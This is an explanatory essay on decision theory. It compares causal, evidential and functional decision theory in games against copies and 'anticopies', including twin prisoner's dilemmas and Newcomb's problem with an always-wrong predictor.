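# Playing against a copy that does the opposite: anticopies in Newcomb-like problems

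## Copies, anticopies and three decision theories

In decision theory, an anticopy of you is an agent or device that reliably makes the opposite choice to yours when there are two options. For example, suppose you sit in a room with two buttons, A and B. A sensor detects which one you press, and a machine in another room presses the other one on its own panel. You win or lose money depending on which buttons are pressed on the two panels. No decision theorist would tell you to ignore how the machine works, because your press causes the machine's.

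The question is harder when no wire connects the rooms. The other party chooses at the same moment as you, or chose yesterday, yet its choice is always the opposite of yours, perhaps because someone built a good model of you, ran it, and entered the reverse of the result. Nothing you do now affects the other panel. Should you still choose as though pressing A meant facing B? Decision theorists have argued for more than fifty years about the corresponding question for copies, where an agent reliably makes the same choice as you without either choice causing the other. The tools for thinking about anticopies come from that argument.

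### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

The argument began with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor forecasts your choice and fixes part of the payoff before you choose. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), following Robert Nozick, describes two boxes in front of you. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). Before leaving, the predictor, whose past forecasts were right 99% of the time, put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that you would one-box.

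The argument for taking both boxes is that box A adds $1,000 whatever box B contains. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing, meaning that it pays more whatever the other party does. The argument for taking only box B is that people who do so nearly always get $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always get $1,000.

The twin prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor with a second person, your twin. You each choose to cooperate or defect, in separate rooms without communicating, and you both know that you reason the same way from the same considerations. Using Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, your winnings are as follows (your twin faces the same table with the roles exchanged).

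| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Defecting pays $1,000 more in either column, so it dominates. Yet twins who both follow that reasoning get $1,000 each, while twins who both reject it get $1 million each.

Newcomb's problem has the same four payoffs, and Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that this is not a coincidence. In the dilemma, you get your million if and only if your partner turns down his thousand, while in Newcomb's problem you get it if and only if you are predicted to turn down yours. Lewis pointed out that the prediction need not come before your choice, as long as you can't affect it. He added that the best way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of him in a replica of his predicament and watch, and that your partner already is such a replica,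 of better or worse quality. A predictor and a copy can therefore stand in for each other, and results about one carry over to the other.

### Three theories, three probabilities

The theories that compete over these cases share one recipe. Write *a* for your act, *b* for the other party's act, and U(a, b) for what you then receive. For each act open to you, multiply every payoff by the probability of the *b* that goes with it, add up the products, and perform the act with the highest total V(a). The theories differ only in which probability goes into the sum (Σ runs over the other party's possible acts):

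- Causal decision theory (CDT): V(a) = Σ P(b) × U(a, b)
- Evidential decision theory (EDT): V(a) = Σ P(b | a) × U(a, b)
- Functional decision theory (FDT): V(a) = Σ P(b | do(F = a)) × U(a, b)

Under CDT you choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. You do not cause the twin's choice or the contents of box B, so you use the same unconditional P(b) to calculate the expected value of each act. Strictly, CDT's weight is P(b | do(a)), where "do" means intervening to set your act to *a*, recomputing everything causally downstream of it, and leaving the rest alone. This weight equals P(b) only when your act has no influence on *b*. Your act does influence *b* in the case of the button machine, which enters B with probability 1 if you press A and 0 if you press B.

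Under EDT, you choose the act with the highest expected payoff, given that you perform it. P(b | a) is the ordinary conditional probability, so it includes any evidence your act gives about the other party, whether or not you can influence them. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past?* describes CDT and EDT as using two kinds of "if". CDT's "if" is counterfactual, meaning that you hold fixed the probability of everything outside your influence and consider what your act would cause. EDT's is conditional, meaning that you update your whole picture of the world on the news that you performed the act.

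Under FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, you choose the output of your decision procedure that would be best, counting everything that depends on that output. Setting the output, F, to *a* changes it wherever the procedure runs, which may be in your head, in your twin's, and in any model of you that a predictor consults. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It holds between two events that vary together because both depend on the output of the same function. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other.

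On their account, causal dependence is a special case of this relation. Their example is a scribe in Paris who writes down what a calculator displays. If it had displayed something else, she would have written something else. The button machine is like a scribe who always writes the wrong letter, so CDT and FDT treat it alike. The two theories can disagree only about an anticopy that the agent's choice does not causally affect.

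EDT and FDT often agree, but they differ in cases like the smoking lesion. In this imaginary world, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer. Smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the standard reading, an EDT agent abstains, since smoking would be evidence of the lesion. A CDT agent smokes, and so does an FDT agent, because the lesion computes nothing and its presence doesn't depend on what your decision procedure outputs. It is unclear how damaging this is to EDT. Carlsmith gives the usual defence that if the lesion works by making you want to smoke, and you have already noticed that you want to, then smoking tells you nothing further and EDT also lets you smoke. But the case does show that the third formula leaves out any correlation that does not run through the output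 of your procedure.

FDT, however, requires knowledge that is harder to get. People dispute when two procedures count as the same, and MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, observe that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would find out by observation and experiment what depends on its procedure's output. Yudkowsky and Soares concede the point and call it perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. CDT has a developed account of how to learn causes from data, and EDT needs only frequencies. With FDT, one has to stipulate the dependence, which is easy when the problem says the other party is a twin and much harder when the other party merely keeps doing the opposite.

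### The ordinary twin as a baseline

In the twin dilemma with a perfect copy, let p be a CDT agent's probability that the twin cooperates. Cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000. Defecting is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which equals p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Defecting is worth $1,000 more for every p, so a CDT agent defects.

Under EDT the twin's cooperation has probability 1 given that you cooperate and 0 given that you defect. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000, so an EDT agent cooperates. An FDT agent gets the same two numbers by reasoning that its decision procedure returns the same output in both rooms, whether that output is "cooperate" or "defect".

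Carlsmith uses CDT's own arithmetic to argue against it. Suppose you are 99% sure that your copy will defect. CDT then values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. But if the copy is a deterministic program running on the same inputs, nobody who cooperates should expect $10,000. That figure comes from imagining that you cooperate while your exact duplicate probably defects, which cannot happen. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) attributes the problem to the CDT agent's causal map, which has no entry for the agent's own decision function and so cannot represent another function whose outputs are correlated with it.

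Lewis held that it is rational to defect however alike the two partners are and however certain they are of deciding alike, because each does better by defecting than he would have done by cooperating, and his partner would have made the same choice either way. When critics object that cooperators and one-boxers end up richer, causal decision theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor pays you according to what you do, regardless of how you decided to do it, so anyone can collect by predictably taking one box.

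Everyone in this exchange agrees that two CDT agents get $1,000 each and two of the other agents get $1,000,000 each. They disagree about whether "what I would have got otherwise" should be worked out with the twin's act held fixed. Holding it fixed seems strange when the twin is a perfect deterministic copy, and Carlsmith's objection looks strong there. The objection weakens as the copy becomes less exact, as Carlsmith himself grants, because much of the sense that you control what your copy does comes from cases where you could do anything, for any reason, and the copy would still do it too.

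In the baseline game, the value of p made no difference to the CDT agent because one act dominated the other. In a game where neither act dominates, CDT's recommendation depends on p, and p may change as you learn what you are about to do. Carlsmith mentions that this makes a CDT agent's decision unstable in some problems, because becoming confident that you will do one act makes the other look better.

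### The match rate

Few real copies are perfect. Copies and anticopies can both be described by a match rate q, the probability that the other party makes the same choice as you, whichever choice you make. A perfect copy has q = 1, a perfect anticopy has q = 0, and someone who tosses a fair coin has q = 0.5.

In the twin dilemma EDT gives:

- Cooperate: q × $1,000,000
- Defect: q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − q × $1,000,000

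At q = 0.99 these come to $990,000 and $11,000, the same as the values of one-boxing and two-boxing against a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The two values are equal at q = 0.5005. Lewis found the same threshold in 1979, in a slightly more general form. He averaged your confidence that the replica chooses as you do given that you take the thousand and given that you decline it, whereas using a single q treats the two as equal. The threshold is strikingly low, so EDT and CDT can disagree even when your partner is barely more likely than a coin to choose as you do. At any lower match rate, the EDT agent also defects and the two theories agree, at least with these payoffs.

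An EDT agent always uses q, while a CDT agent uses p instead when the other party is out of causal reach. An FDT agent uses q if the two choices agree because the same procedure produces both. If they agree because of something like the lesion, the FDT agent uses p, as the CDT agent would. Presumably the same distinction applies when q is near 0, though it is less obvious what it would mean for one procedure to produce two opposite choices.

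### Three situations that sound alike

"It does the opposite" is a loose phrase, and it can cover three quite different predicaments.

In one of them, the other party actually does the opposite of what you do, and q is close to 0. Only this one involves an anticopy in the strict sense.

In another, you want the other party to do the opposite. This depends on the payoffs and implies nothing about q. The ordinary twin dilemma is an example, since the best result in the table, $1,001,000, requires your twin to cooperate while you defect. Carlsmith gives a purer example, in which you and your perfect copy each have a whiteboard and you receive ten million dollars if you make the two boards different. You want a mismatch but cannot produce one, because q is 1. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* contains a game of the same type, in which two exact copies each call heads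 or tails and win only if their calls differ.

In the remaining predicament, a predictor foresees your choice correctly and arranges the payoff against you. Suppose she puts a prize in whichever of two closed boxes she expects you not to open, and every time you open a box, it is empty. Her forecast matches your choice each time, so if the forecast counts as her choice, q is close to 1, even though she may seem to do the opposite of what you do. You lose because of her rule for placing the prize. If she put it in the box she expects you to open, with equally accurate forecasts, you would win every time.

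You could not tell this predictor from a true anticopy by looking at the boxes. If a forecaster tries to help you by putting the prize in the box she expects you to take, but is always wrong, you will always find your box empty, just as you would if she were always right and wanted you to lose.

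## A prisoner's dilemma against an anticopy

Suppose the other party in the twin dilemma is an anticopy and the payoffs are unchanged. If you cooperate, the anticopy defects and you get nothing. If you defect, it cooperates and you get $1,001,000, the largest payoff in the table, which you could never get against a perfect copy.

CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend defecting. A CDT agent defects because defecting still pays $1,000 more whatever the other party does. An EDT agent defects because it expects $1,001,000 if it defects and $0 if it cooperates. An FDT agent makes the same comparison if the anticopy's choice depends on the output of the agent's own procedure, and otherwise defects for the same reason as a CDT agent.

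### How alike the players must be

An EDT agent defects even against an imperfect anticopy, as long as the match rate q is below 0.5005. If the anticopy does the opposite 99% of the time, q is 0.01, and the expected payoff is $10,000 for cooperating and $991,000 for defecting.

Other amounts of money would give the same verdict, as long as the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) writes T for what you get by defecting alone, R for what you get if both cooperate, P if both defect, and S if you cooperate alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Cooperating is then worth qR + (1 − q)S to an EDT agent and defecting is worth qP + (1 − q)T, so cooperating is better only if

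q > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

Because T is higher than R and S is lower than P, T − S is always larger than R − P. The threshold is therefore above one half in every prisoner's dilemma. An anticopy's match rate is by definition below one half, so an EDT agent never cooperates with one in this game.

The more the players can gain from each other, the closer the threshold is to one half. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Bill has a blue cap but prefers red, Rose has a red cap but prefers blue, and each decides whether to keep their cap or give it to the other. If each values the other's cap at k times their own, the threshold is (k + 1)/2k, which is 0.75 for k = 2. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online primer on alternatives to CDT, gives the same threshold for prison terms of zero, one, two and three years. The twin dilemma is equivalent to the cap exchange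 with k = 1,000, so its threshold is very close to one half.

Lewis gives this formula in a different form, (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. In a footnote he considers partners who fall below the threshold, perhaps because they are unlike each other or because both are apt to choose at random. He writes that taking the thousand is then rational on any conception of rationality. The formula also covers a partner who always does the opposite, and whose reliability is therefore zero, though Lewis does not discuss that case.

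### The mutual-benefit game

The theories have so far agreed about how to play against an anticopy, but this depends on the payoffs, and a small fee is enough to make them disagree.

Suppose each player must pay $2,000 to defect. Cooperating now pays $1,000 more than defecting whatever the other player does, so a CDT agent cooperates. The anticopy defects, and the CDT agent gets nothing. An EDT agent defects and leaves with $999,000 after the fee. Without the fee, both agents would defect, but the CDT agent would consider defecting only $1,000 better than cooperating, while the EDT agent would consider it $1,001,000 better.

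The mutual-benefit game has the same structure with simpler payoffs. It is a constructed example and does not come from the literature. You and the other party each choose A or B. Each of you gets $1,000 for doing A, and each of you gets $1,000,000 if the other does A. Your winnings are:

| | Other does A | Other does B |
|---|---|---|
| You do A | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| You do B | $1,000,000 | $0 |

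(If you call cooperating A, the dilemma with the fee is this game with every payoff $1,000 lower.)

With an ordinary partner the choice is easy, because A dominates B. If both players choose A, each gets the best result in the table, so what is good for one player is also good for the pair.

If you do A against a perfect anticopy, the other party does B and you get $1,000. If you do B, the other party does A and you get $1,000,000. A CDT agent does A, because A adds $1,000 to whatever the agent gets from the other party's choice. An EDT agent does B. An FDT agent does B if the anticopy's choice depends on the agent's procedure, and A otherwise.

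For an anticopy that sometimes fails, the EDT agent's values are:

- A: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = $1,000 + q × $1,000,000
- B: (1 − q) × $1,000,000 = $1,000,000 − q × $1,000,000

The EDT agent prefers A only if q exceeds 0.4995. At q = 0.01, A is worth $11,000 and B is worth $990,000. Even at q = 0.49, when the other party is only slightly more likely to differ from you than to match you, A is worth $491,000 and B is worth $510,000. An EDT agent who is unsure whether q is 0.49 or 0.51 has little basis for choosing, because a small change in the estimate reverses which option it prefers. A CDT agent does A whatever the value of q.

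Putting the two games side by side, with perfect copies and anticopies and with FDT's condition met, the acts and winnings are as follows.

| | Facing a copy | Facing an anticopy |
|---|---|---|
| Twin dilemma | CDT defects: $1,000. EDT and FDT cooperate: $1,000,000 | All defect: $1,001,000 |
| Mutual-benefit game | All do A: $1,001,000 | CDT does A: $1,000. EDT and FDT do B: $1,000,000 |

In both games, the dominant act earns an extra $1,000, while the other party controls the million. The theories disagree when taking the $1,000 is strong evidence that the million is not coming. This happens in the twin dilemma when the other party is a copy, because a copy of someone who defects also defects, and in the mutual-benefit game when the other party is an anticopy. In the other two cases, taking the $1,000 is evidence that the million is coming, so nobody has a reason to turn down the $1,000.

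The two cells where the theories disagree contain the same figures because your decision is the same in both. If you call your own defecting A and cooperating B, but call the twin's cooperating A and defecting B, your payoffs in the twin dilemma form exactly the mutual-benefit table. A twin who defects whenever you defect now does B whenever you do A, so the twin counts as an anticopy without behaving any differently.

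The renaming preserves your payoffs but not the other party's. A twin who does what we now call A gives up $1,000, whereas the other party in the mutual-benefit game earns $1,000 by doing A. You can still predict the other party's choice from the match rate, without considering its interests. But the difference raises a doubt about what kind of agent the anticopy could be, since two players who both want to be the only one doing B cannot both succeed.

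Lewis's analysis of Newcomb's problem also fits the mutual-benefit game. He says that you must get the million if and only if the outcome of some process you cannot affect would justify predicting that you leave the thousand. An anticopy's choice is as good a basis for predicting yours as a copy's, provided you reverse it. In the mutual-benefit game, you get the million if the anticopy does A, which also justifies predicting that you do B and leave your thousand. The condition fails in the prisoner's dilemma with an anticopy, because the anticopy cooperates, and brings you the million, exactly when you take the thousand.

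Anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem for Lewis's reason should do A here. The other party has done A or will do A regardless of what you choose, and you may as well have the extra $1,000. Leslie (1991) takes the opposing view and introduces the term "quasi-causing" for what a person ensures by acting when an exact double must do likewise. If he wants a bird killed in the other half of a universe whose halves match, he need only throw a stone in the right way in his own half. Leslie grants that this is not true causation, but holds that it is just as good for guaranteeing that things get done, and he complains that Lewis does not accept the force of his own points. By Leslie's reasoning, doing B when facing a perfect anticopy would guarantee that the anticopy does A.

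Carlsmith's complaint about CDT's arithmetic applies here too. A CDT agent who is confident of doing A expects the anticopy to do B, and so values B at close to $0. But an agent who does B against a reliable anticopy should not expect to get nothing. The CDT agent can answer that B would have paid $0 *given what the anticopy in fact did*, which is the quantity CDT is meant to measure. Lewis and Leslie disagree about whether it is the right quantity to measure.

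### The fallacy of the twins

Some game theorists would say that these comparisons start from a mistake. The economist Ken Binmore criticises what he calls the "fallacy of the twins" in *Game Theory* (2007). According to this argument, two rational people who face the same problem must choose the same act, so they will both cooperate or both defect. Since each prefers mutual cooperation, each should cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the argument to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and quotes a later version that compares the players to two good students who must get the same answer to the same sum.

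Binmore replies that the prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players choose independently. If your twin will do whatever you do, there is really only one player, and cooperating is correct, but the game is not the prisoner's dilemma. Lowering the match rate does not change this, in his view, because any correlation means that the players are not choosing independently. In *Why all the fuss?* (Binmore, 2015), he still regards the standard analysis as trivial and the attempts to refute it as fallacious.

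A perfect copy confines play to the two cells of the payoff table in which the choices match, and a perfect anticopy confines it to the two in which they differ. If the objection succeeds against copies, it should also succeed against anticopies. In the prisoner's dilemma this doesn't change the choice, since a lone player choosing between $0 and $1,001,000 would also defect. In the mutual-benefit game, however, a lone player choosing between $1,000 and $1,000,000 would do B, while someone playing the two-player game as Binmore understands it would do A.

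The natural reply is that calling the other party an anticopy describes your evidence and doesn't change your options. You could still press either button, and each of the four cells still shows what you would receive if that combination occurred. You have only learned that two of the combinations won't occur.

A game theory teacher commenting on *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes a case in which the rules do change. Both players submit their moves, then the organisers pick one player at random and change the other player's move to match. The commenter uses this case to argue, correctly, that forced matching makes for a very different game. There is a one-half chance that your submitted move will determine both players' moves, and if it does, cooperating earns you $999,000 more than defecting. A CDT agent therefore values cooperating at $499,500 more than defecting,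 and cooperates.

The same alteration works for anticopies. If the organisers of the mutual-benefit game pick one player and set the other's move to the opposite, a CDT agent prefers B to A, again by $499,500, because B has a real chance of causing the other party to do A. Against an ordinary anticopy, whose move nobody alters, the same agent does A. If learning that the other party is an anticopy had the same effect as this rule, CDT would recommend B in both cases. It doesn't, so causal decision theorists themselves have reason to distinguish evidence about the other party's move from rules that set it.

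The existence of cells that never occur also doesn't show that a player lacks a choice. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a man called Dave who will buy either a red or a blue voucher from you. Dave works out from yesterday's state of the universe which colour you would take. He pays $10 for your voucher if the answer is blue and $1 if it is red, and he adds $5 for any red voucher. People who take blue get $10 and those who take red get $6. Nobody ever gets the $15 that would come from taking red after Dave has worked out that you would take blue. It would be odd to conclude from this that you are not choosing between two vouchers. If perfect predictability removed your options, no deterministic agent would ever have any, and there would be no decision for CDT to apply to either.

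Part of the dispute is about what counts as a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford encyclopedia defines the game by the order of its payoffs, regardless of how alike the players are. Binmore's definition also requires the players to choose independently. He can define the term that way, but renaming the game doesn't help someone facing an anticopy decide which button to press.

Part of Binmore's argument doesn't depend on the name. He points out that if both players are rational, and only one of the two acts is rational, then Bob will do that act rather than match Alice "whatever strategy she chooses". This is a good objection to arguing from shared rationality alone. Commenters on the primer *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner’s Dilemma* make a similar objection, that two rational agents may have different goals or run quite different algorithms. But players can match for reasons other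 than rationality. Lewis notes that partners may also be alike because they are prone to the same sorts of *irrationality*. A deterministic copy matches you because it runs your program, however good or bad the program is.

Shared rationality cannot produce an anticopy. If A is the only rational act in the mutual-benefit game, two rational players both do A and their choices match. An agent that reliably differs from a rational player must either reliably act irrationally or be a device that reverses a model's answer. Evidence for a low match rate therefore has to come from how the other party works or from its record.

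Binmore made a related demand in the 1980s, in a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote. He wrote that a player must be able to cope with opponents who reason differently, and should be able to exploit their bad play. Otherwise the player is like a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that he would have won if the others had played correctly. An agent who cooperated with everyone because of the twin argument would fall far short of this demand, and would get nothing against an anticopy. An EDT agent meets it, at least here, because the agent cooperates when q is high and defects when q is low. Barasz and colleagues also describe a simple program that reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if the code is identical to its own. Two such programs cooperate with each other. Against a version with its output reversed, the program defects because the code differs, while the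 reversed version cooperates.

Binmore's remaining objection is that no amount of correlation can make it right to choose a dominated act. Lewis makes the same claim without denying that twins are playing a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks such dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life", often between people who are rather poor replicas of each other. That is hard to reconcile with Binmore's definition, because real partners have usually learned from similar experiences and their choices are rarely quite uncorrelated. If any correlation disqualified them, few people would ever have been in a prisoner's dilemma. It seems better to accept that correlated players can be in one, and to argue directly about whether an agent should act on the correlation.

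## Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is always wrong

In Newcomb's problem, a counterpart to an anticopy is a predictor who is always wrong. She predicts that one-boxers will two-box and that two-boxers will one-box. Suppose the rest of the problem stays the same, so that she puts the million in box B if and only if she predicted that you would one-box.

If you take only box B, she predicted that you would take both, so box B is empty and you get nothing. If you take both, she predicted that you would take only box B, so you get $1,001,000, an outcome that rarely happens with an accurate predictor. All three theories recommend taking both boxes, just as they recommended defecting against an anticopy in the prisoner's dilemma.

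The rule can also be reversed, so that she puts the million in box B if and only if she predicted that you would *two-box*. If you take only box B, she wrongly predicted two-boxing, and you get $1,000,000. If you take both, she wrongly predicted one-boxing and left box B empty, so you get $1,000. The two reversals cancel out, so the payoffs and the dispute are the same as in the original problem. A CDT agent takes both boxes, and an EDT agent takes only box B. An FDT agent also takes only box B, provided that the forecast depends on the output of the agent's procedure, as it does if the predictor models that procedure and then writes down the opposite answer.

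With FDT's condition met, the four combinations come out as follows.

| Predictor | Rule for the million | CDT | EDT and FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Usual | Two-boxes: $1,000 | One-box: $1,000,000 |
| Always wrong | Usual | Two-boxes: $1,001,000 | Two-box: $1,001,000 |
| Always right | Reversed | Two-boxes: $1,001,000 | Two-box: $1,001,000 |
| Always wrong | Reversed | Two-boxes: $1,000 | One-box: $1,000,000 |

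### How the million depends on the act

An EDT agent can ignore the forecast. Let m₁ be the probability that box B holds the million given that you one-box, and m₂ the probability that it does given that you two-box. One-boxing is worth m₁ × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + m₂ × $1,000,000. One-boxing is better if and only if m₁ − m₂ is greater than 0.001. The difference is 1 in the first and last rows of the table and −1 in the middle two.

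"Always wrong" therefore describes only an intermediate step. Suppose the predictor writes her forecast on a card and an assistant fills the box. You know only that one-boxers find the million and two-boxers don't. Perhaps she is always right and the assistant follows the usual rule, or perhaps she is always wrong and the assistant reverses it. As long as she works from the same model of you in both cases, learning which is true would give you no reason to change your choice under any of the three theories.

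Lewis doesn't require anyone to regard the process that decides whether you get the million as a prediction. A computer could send a pulse of current to a machine that supplies the money, or people could fill the box without thinking about what you will do. In the last row, a card saying "two boxes" brings the million. Because the predictor is always wrong, that card justifies predicting that you will leave the thousand, so the row meets Lewis's condition for a Newcomb problem. The second row doesn't meet it, even though it keeps the familiar rule.

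### Accuracy as information

If a predictor is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and we count her forecast as the other party's choice, the match rate q is her accuracy. Under the usual rule, m₁ is q and m₂ is 1 − q, so the difference m₁ − m₂ is 2q − 1. Under the reversed rule, it is 1 − 2q. In the first two rows of the table, an EDT agent one-boxes when the accuracy is above 0.5005 and two-boxes when it is below. In the last two rows, the agent one-boxes when the accuracy is below 0.4995 and two-boxes when it is above. A CDT agent two-boxes at every accuracy in every row.

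When the predictor's accuracy is between 0.4995 and 0.5005, the EDT agent two-boxes under either rule, because the forecast is too weakly correlated with its choice to justify giving up $1,000. This range widens as the large prize shrinks relative to the small one. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that if the large prize is ten times the small one, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the accuracy is above 0.55. Under the reversed rule, the accuracy would have to be below 0.45.

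An EDT agent assigns the same expected values, $600,000 to one-boxing and $401,000 to two-boxing, whether the predictor is right 60% of the time under the usual rule or wrong 60% of the time under the reversed rule. Robert Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal, who favours two-boxing in any realistic version of the problem, thinks many people would still take only one.

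If half of all players one-box, and the predictor is right with probability q about both kinds of player, her forecast carries 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits of information about a player's choice. That is one bit, enough to settle a choice between two options, when q is either 1 or 0. It is about 0.53 bits when q is 0.9 or 0.1, and zero when q is 0.5. At EDT's thresholds it is less than a millionth of a bit, which is very little evidence for turning down a certain $1,000.

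An always-wrong predictor is thus as well informed as an always-right one. *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* points out that someone who answers true-or-false questions at random still gets half of them right, and that you can't reach the truth just by negating the conclusions of faulty reasoning. A predictor that is wrong about you every time must somehow track what you will do. The easiest way to make such a predictor is probably to take an accurate one and introduce a clerical error, such as swapped headings on a spreadsheet.

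Moderately accurate predictors of this kind may be feasible. Neal describes one who sorts people into categories by their history and by what she observes, then uses records of how often people in each category took one box or two. He argues that someone with enough money and few scruples could create such a predictor today, because nearly every trait differs somewhat between groups. If he is right, reversing the forecasts would produce a predictor who is wrong as often as the original is right.

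### Wrong about whom?

A predictor's overall record can mislead because it may not show how her forecasts vary with the player's choice, which is what matters. Suppose 99% of players two-box, and a predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody. She is wrong 99% of the time. But under the reversed rule she leaves box B empty for everybody, so anyone who one-boxes because she is usually wrong gets nothing.

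A predictor who always predicts one-boxing is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer. The average of her accuracy rates for the two groups, which is the quantity in Lewis's threshold, is 0.5, the same as for a coin. Neal excludes such a predictor by requiring the same accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers. He contrasts this with Isaac Levi, who took a highly accurate predictor to be one who is usually right overall, and concluded that Newcomb's problem has no determinate solution. Neal's requirement seems more natural, since it measures the predictor's skill and doesn't depend on how many players two-box.

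A similar mistake can arise in a single case. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici, 2023) discusses Jordan Howard Sobel's example of a prisoner who is nearly certain what he will do and nearly certain, on independent grounds, that the other prisoner will do the same. He can be confident that they will match, but if he did something else, that would be no evidence that the other prisoner had done so too. The example also works for mismatches. You might be sure that you will two-box and sure, from a glimpse of the predictor's notes, that she predicted one-boxing. You would then be sure that she is wrong, but your choice would be no evidence about what is in the box.

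Even if a predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, your own act may give you no evidence about what she predicted. In an example of Neal's, every player uses a chance device. Half of them one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly. She forecasts each group's more likely act, so she is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. But if you have decided to one-box with probability 0.8, you know that she forecast one-boxing. Her forecast will be right only if your device picks one box, but under the usual rule the million is there either way.

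Neal therefore adds the condition that, given your choice, nothing else you know should change your estimate of the predictor's accuracy. He uses it to criticise a story by Christopher Viger and colleagues, in which an oracle called Cassandra is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks contestants only whether they are graduate students in philosophy. A philosophy student knows that her classmates overwhelmingly favour two-boxing, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, and might as well take the $1,000. If Cassandra were reliably wrong about philosophy students, the student could work out that the box was full, and would again have no reason to leave the $1,000.

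### A simulation with its answer reversed

A predictor who only sorts people into categories is unlikely to be right, or wrong, nearly every time. Neal argues that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the player's thoughts, which is impossible with present technology and perhaps with any technology. If so, a predictor who is almost always wrong would also have to simulate the player's thoughts, and then predict the opposite of the simulated choice.

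Functionalism holds that the right pattern of processing is enough for consciousness. On this view, the simulated player would be conscious and unable to tell that it was a simulation. Neal concludes that CDT then recommends one-boxing in the standard problem, because you may be the simulation, and the simulation's choice causes the forecast.

Neal's reasoning also applies to a simulation whose answer the predictor reverses. Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the real player or the simulation, and you want the real player to get as much money as possible. Under the reversed rule, a simulation that one-boxes causes the predictor to write down "two boxes" and fill box B. One-boxing therefore has a one-half chance of bringing $1,000,000, while two-boxing has a one-half chance of adding $1,000. A CDT agent one-boxes, because doing so has an expected value $499,500 higher. Under the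 usual rule, a simulation that two-boxes causes the predictor to write down "one box" and fill box B, so a CDT agent two-boxes. With simulations of this kind, CDT agrees with EDT in all four rows of the table.

Neal admits that this might seem to break the rules of Newcomb's problem, and the objection has some merit. The problem is supposed to involve a forecast that your choice can't affect, but here you think there is an even chance that your choice produces the forecast.

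### Newcomb's problem as an anti-coordination game

The standard problem can also be read as an anti-coordination game, in which the players do best by choosing differently. This reading also treats your decision as occurring twice, once when you take the boxes and once when the predictor estimates what you will do. You would get the most, $1,001,000, by two-boxing when the estimate is that you will one-box. But whatever leads you to two-box also leads an accurate predictor to estimate that you will two-box, so the best you can do is one-box both times.

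On the same reading, it doesn't matter whether you call the problem an anti-coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma. The two games differ only in their payoffs when the players choose differently, which you and your estimate never do. The argument also doesn't require you and a copy to have opposed aims. Even if you both only wanted one of you, no matter which, to get as much as possible, you would still do best by cooperating, because you couldn't arrange for one to cooperate while the other defects.

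Newcomb's problem is only loosely an anti-coordination game. In an ordinary one, you do well whenever you and the other player choose differently. In Newcomb's problem, only one of the two mismatches is good for you, since you get nothing if you one-box when the predictor expected you to two-box. This makes no practical difference with an accurate predictor, but with an always-wrong predictor, mismatches are the only results that occur. If both mismatches paid $1,001,000, you could choose either act. With Newcomb's payoffs and the usual rule, you have to two-box, and you then get the $1,001,000 that you couldn't get with an accurate predictor.

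One objection to this reading is that an estimate is not a second player. A predictor who runs a faithful simulation of you may create a second agent, but one who consults your school records does not. The difference can matter a great deal when the prediction is about pain. You could find out whether someone would enjoy being eaten by piranhas by simulating him in detail, which might make somebody suffer, or just by reflecting that most people dislike severe pain. The usual reply is that this concerns how we should treat copies, and that sensible decision theories will give similar advice about the boxes either way.

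Philosophers also dispute how Newcomb's problem relates to the prisoner's dilemma. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, describes the dilemma as a "symmetricized" Newcomb problem, in which both players' choices are assumed to be predictable. José Luis Bermúdez objects that Newcomb's problem involves a parametric choice, made against a fixed background, while the prisoner's dilemma involves a strategic choice, in which the other party is also choosing with you in mind. Badici replies that two Newcomb problems side by side contain enough game theory to count as a strategic game.

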